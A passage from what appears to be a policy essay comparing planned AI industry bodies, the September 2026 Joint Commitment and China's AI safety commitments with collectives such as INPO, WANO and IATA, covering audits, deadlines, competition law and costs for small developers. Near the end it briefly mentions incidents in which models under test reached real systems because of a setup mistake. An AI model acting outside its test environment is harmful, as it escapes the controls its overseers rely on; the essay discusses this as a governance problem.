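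A voluntary Standards Authority would probably be closer to a club. A developer could submit its model for testing and advertise the result, while others could decline to take part. Voluntary testing might be enough if large customers, insurers or government departments refused to buy untested models. IATA's audit became hard to avoid in much the same way, after airlines and regulators began to rely on it. But a developer that sold mainly to the public, or gave its model away, could do without the Authority's approval.

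Developers could also use the Authority as a collective that keeps test results private and helps companies that fail. They would first have to agree on how to compare models. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published three days before the report of the planned body, calls for common measurements and procedures for reporting incidents. INPO's chief executives can rank one another's plants because its inspectors use the same performance objectives at every plant. Without common measurements, a developer could dismiss a poor result as the product of a different test.

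### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI) signed a set of promises at the White House. The document is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

According to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had the idea after talking with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the companies met the president, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. As with the founding of INPO, companies under political pressure drew up the plan before the government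 imposed one.

New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) puts the document at under 400 words, with four main points. Each company promises strong internal controls on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and staff with enough authority to oversee them. It also promises to hire an independent auditor and to have a board committee review the findings of the internal and external checks. The companies accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law over time. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but there are no penalties for breaking it.

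The original document had no dates either. The companies agreed on dates in early December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) gives the timetable in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
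| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether the company is keeping its promises |

The standards due in January are internal, so each company apparently writes its own. The auditor would then check whether the company had met its own standard. A strict developer might fail its audit while a lax one passed, and nobody could rank the two. Early Responsible Care had a similar weakness, because each chemical company set its own target for reducing pollution.

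IATA's audit shows how a weak first deadline can lead to stricter requirements. At first, IATA's members only had to sign a contract for an audit, which is roughly what the AI companies must do by 31 December. IATA later expelled airlines that did not complete the audit or correct the problems. The AI companies have no deadline for completing their audits, no duty to correct the problems found, and no membership that could be revoked.

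The planned Standards Authority could fill some of these gaps. It could replace the six internal standards with a common one and certify the auditors, which would matter because each company chooses and pays its own. But the companies are due to hire auditors before the Authority exists, and three of the six signatories have no reported part in planning it.

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested advanced models for three years, offers to work with developers on common methods that could later become formal standards. It does not want to make them compulsory. Its technical help could be most useful to developers that cannot afford large safety teams, if they accept it.

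### Arguments for and against self-regulation

Supporters argue that companies understand their models better than officials do and can change their methods as the technology changes. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

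Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that the companies already have internal safety systems and now need independent bodies to set standards and audit them. He prefers this to a regulator under the White House's control. The argument has some force, since Trump, who dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" in September, might appoint a regulator who would ignore them. But it supports an independent standard-setter, and a body that three developers founded and paid for would have to prove that it was independent of them.

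Critics doubt that companies will restrain themselves when doing so is expensive. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the harm. Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding international rules. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, pointed to the hacking incidents and warned that their consequences would grow as models improved. INPO's history partly supports these critics. Philadelphia Electric ignored INPO's private warnings about Peach Bottom until the NRC closed the plant. No American agency has a comparable history of shutting down AI models.

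California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and courts can award damages against them. If the plaintiffs win, the lawsuit over Hugging Face might do more than the accord to make developers isolate their test systems.

Gomez's objection concerns small developers. "The dispute is over who writes them," he wrote of the industry's rules. If testing a model cost a hypothetical $20 million, a company with annual sales of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its sales on the test, while one with sales of $100 million would spend 20%. Large developers could therefore support a strict standard partly because it would hurt their smaller competitors more. Gomez has a commercial interest in this argument, though that does not affect the arithmetic.

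A collective would have a reason to reduce that burden, because it wants small and weak firms to take part. It could charge members according to their sales and test small companies' models at cost or for free. IATA waived fees and paid for training when it made its audit compulsory. If the founders of the Standards Authority charged every developer the same, they would behave more like the cartel Gomez describes.

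Competition law is a greater danger for the AI companies than for most associations, because the safety measure they discuss most is slowing down. Altman said in September that he wanted the industry to coordinate so that it had "enough time to do this safely". If three leading competitors agree to delay their next products, a court may see an agreement to limit supply. The companies could argue that the delay protects the public, but the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978 from a society of engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price and claimed that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings.

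A common testing standard would be easier to defend than a common pause, especially if each company still decided when to release its model. Punishing outsiders would be harder to defend. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out much of the computing power that other developers need. Refusing to serve a competitor that had failed the Authority's tests might work as well as the threat of losing insurance does for INPO, but it would also look like a boycott. Supervision by a federal agency, as at FINRA, would give the companies better legal protection than they would have if they went ahead without the government.

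### China's promises and who is behind them

In December 2024 China's AI Industry Alliance published safety commitments, which 17 companies initially signed, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Tencent. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers, protect data and computer systems, be more open about their work and study the risks of advanced AI. American developers have made similar promises. Most of these promises would count as weak in Nash's ranking of industry codes, because they require policies and procedures but no measurable results.

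Signatories could strengthen the commitments by publishing their test results. But a company's report on its own progress is weak evidence unless someone checks it, as the early years of Responsible Care showed.

The Alliance has company members, but government ministries guided its creation in 2017, and it operates from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. It is best described as a mixture of an industry association and an arm of the state. The reform plan of April 2026, which should loosen the ties between Chinese associations and the government, may change this. It would be a good sign of independence if the companies chose the Alliance's leaders and paid most of its costs.

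Closeness to the state has advantages. Since 2023 China's internet regulator has required developers to pass a security assessment and register before they offer many chatbots and similar services to the public. If officials treated the Alliance's commitments as part of that process, companies would have a stronger reason to keep them than American companies have to keep theirs. But the existing rules deal mostly with what a chatbot might tell the public, and less with whether a model could break into a computer network.

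The disadvantage is that companies may not report their problems. INPO's members accept frank criticism partly because its reports stay within the industry. A Chinese developer that told the Alliance about a dangerous fault might in effect be telling the ministry, which could delay the developer's product.

Despite its name, the China AI Safety and Development Association consists mainly of universities and research institutes, such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than companies. It appeared in February 2025, around the time of an international AI summit in Paris, as China's counterpart to the safety institutes that Britain and other governments had set up. Many of its participants depend on the state, and they represent China in talks with foreign scientists and officials. They could develop tests that companies use, but they are not protecting the reputations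 of competing companies, so Ding and Li's theory does not cover them.

A few Chinese companies have also joined an international agreement. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish frameworks that set out which risks from their models would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Zhipu AI was the only signatory from mainland China at first, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. By late 2025 the American evaluator METR knew of twelve companies that had published such a framework, and none was Chinese.

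The Seoul commitments are the closest Chinese and American developers have come to a common code. Companies signed them individually, at the invitation of the British and South Korean governments, and no association follows up on them. So when a signatory did not publish its framework, nobody was responsible for sending an engineer to help write one or for telling the other chief executives.

### How the new bodies compare with WANO

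The table compares these bodies with WANO, the clearest example of a reputation collective. It leaves out the China AI Safety and Development Association because that is not a body of firms.

| Body | Members | Outside inspection | Private ranking | Help for weak firms | Backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WANO | All operators of commercial reactors | Peer review every four years | Grades from 1 to 5 | Visits and expert help | National regulators, some of them weak |
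| Frontier Model Forum | Six large American companies by 2024 | None | None | Shared warnings | None of its own |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Three companies planning it | Tests and certified auditors | Not decided publicly | Not decided publicly | None announced |
| Joint Commitment | Six companies | An auditor that each company hires | None | None | None, unless Congress acts |
| AI Industry Alliance (China) | 17 first signatories of its commitments | No known inspections | None known | None known | State regulators, mainly for content |

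Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take part in all three American bodies. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum but did not sign the Joint Commitment, while Nvidia and SpaceX signed it but were not among the Forum's first six members. A weak developer could therefore stay out of whichever body proved strictest.

Frontier developers, unlike China's many thousands of chemical firms, are few enough for one team to visit them all in a year, which is a point in the theory's favour. The team would have to return often, because a company can replace its main model within months, whereas a reactor changes little between WANO's reviews. There are also more potential weak links than developers. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone with enough computing power can run the model and remove its safeguards. No association could inspect all those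 users, so it would have to concentrate on what developers do before they publish.

Peer review is the hardest part of WANO's system to copy. Unlike the American utilities, AI developers compete for the same customers, and an engineer who spent two weeks inside a rival's laboratory might learn methods worth billions of dollars. Outside auditors avoid much of this risk, but they cannot lend a struggling company staff who have solved the same problem elsewhere.

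The summer's incidents suggest that developers could begin by checking one another's test setups. Anthropic's models reached real systems because of a mistake in setting up a test. Engineers from another company could look for such mistakes without seeing how the model was trained, and correcting them should cost far less than delaying a release. The leading developers could offer these checks to every competitor, including Cohere and the Chinese companies, which a certification club has little reason to do.
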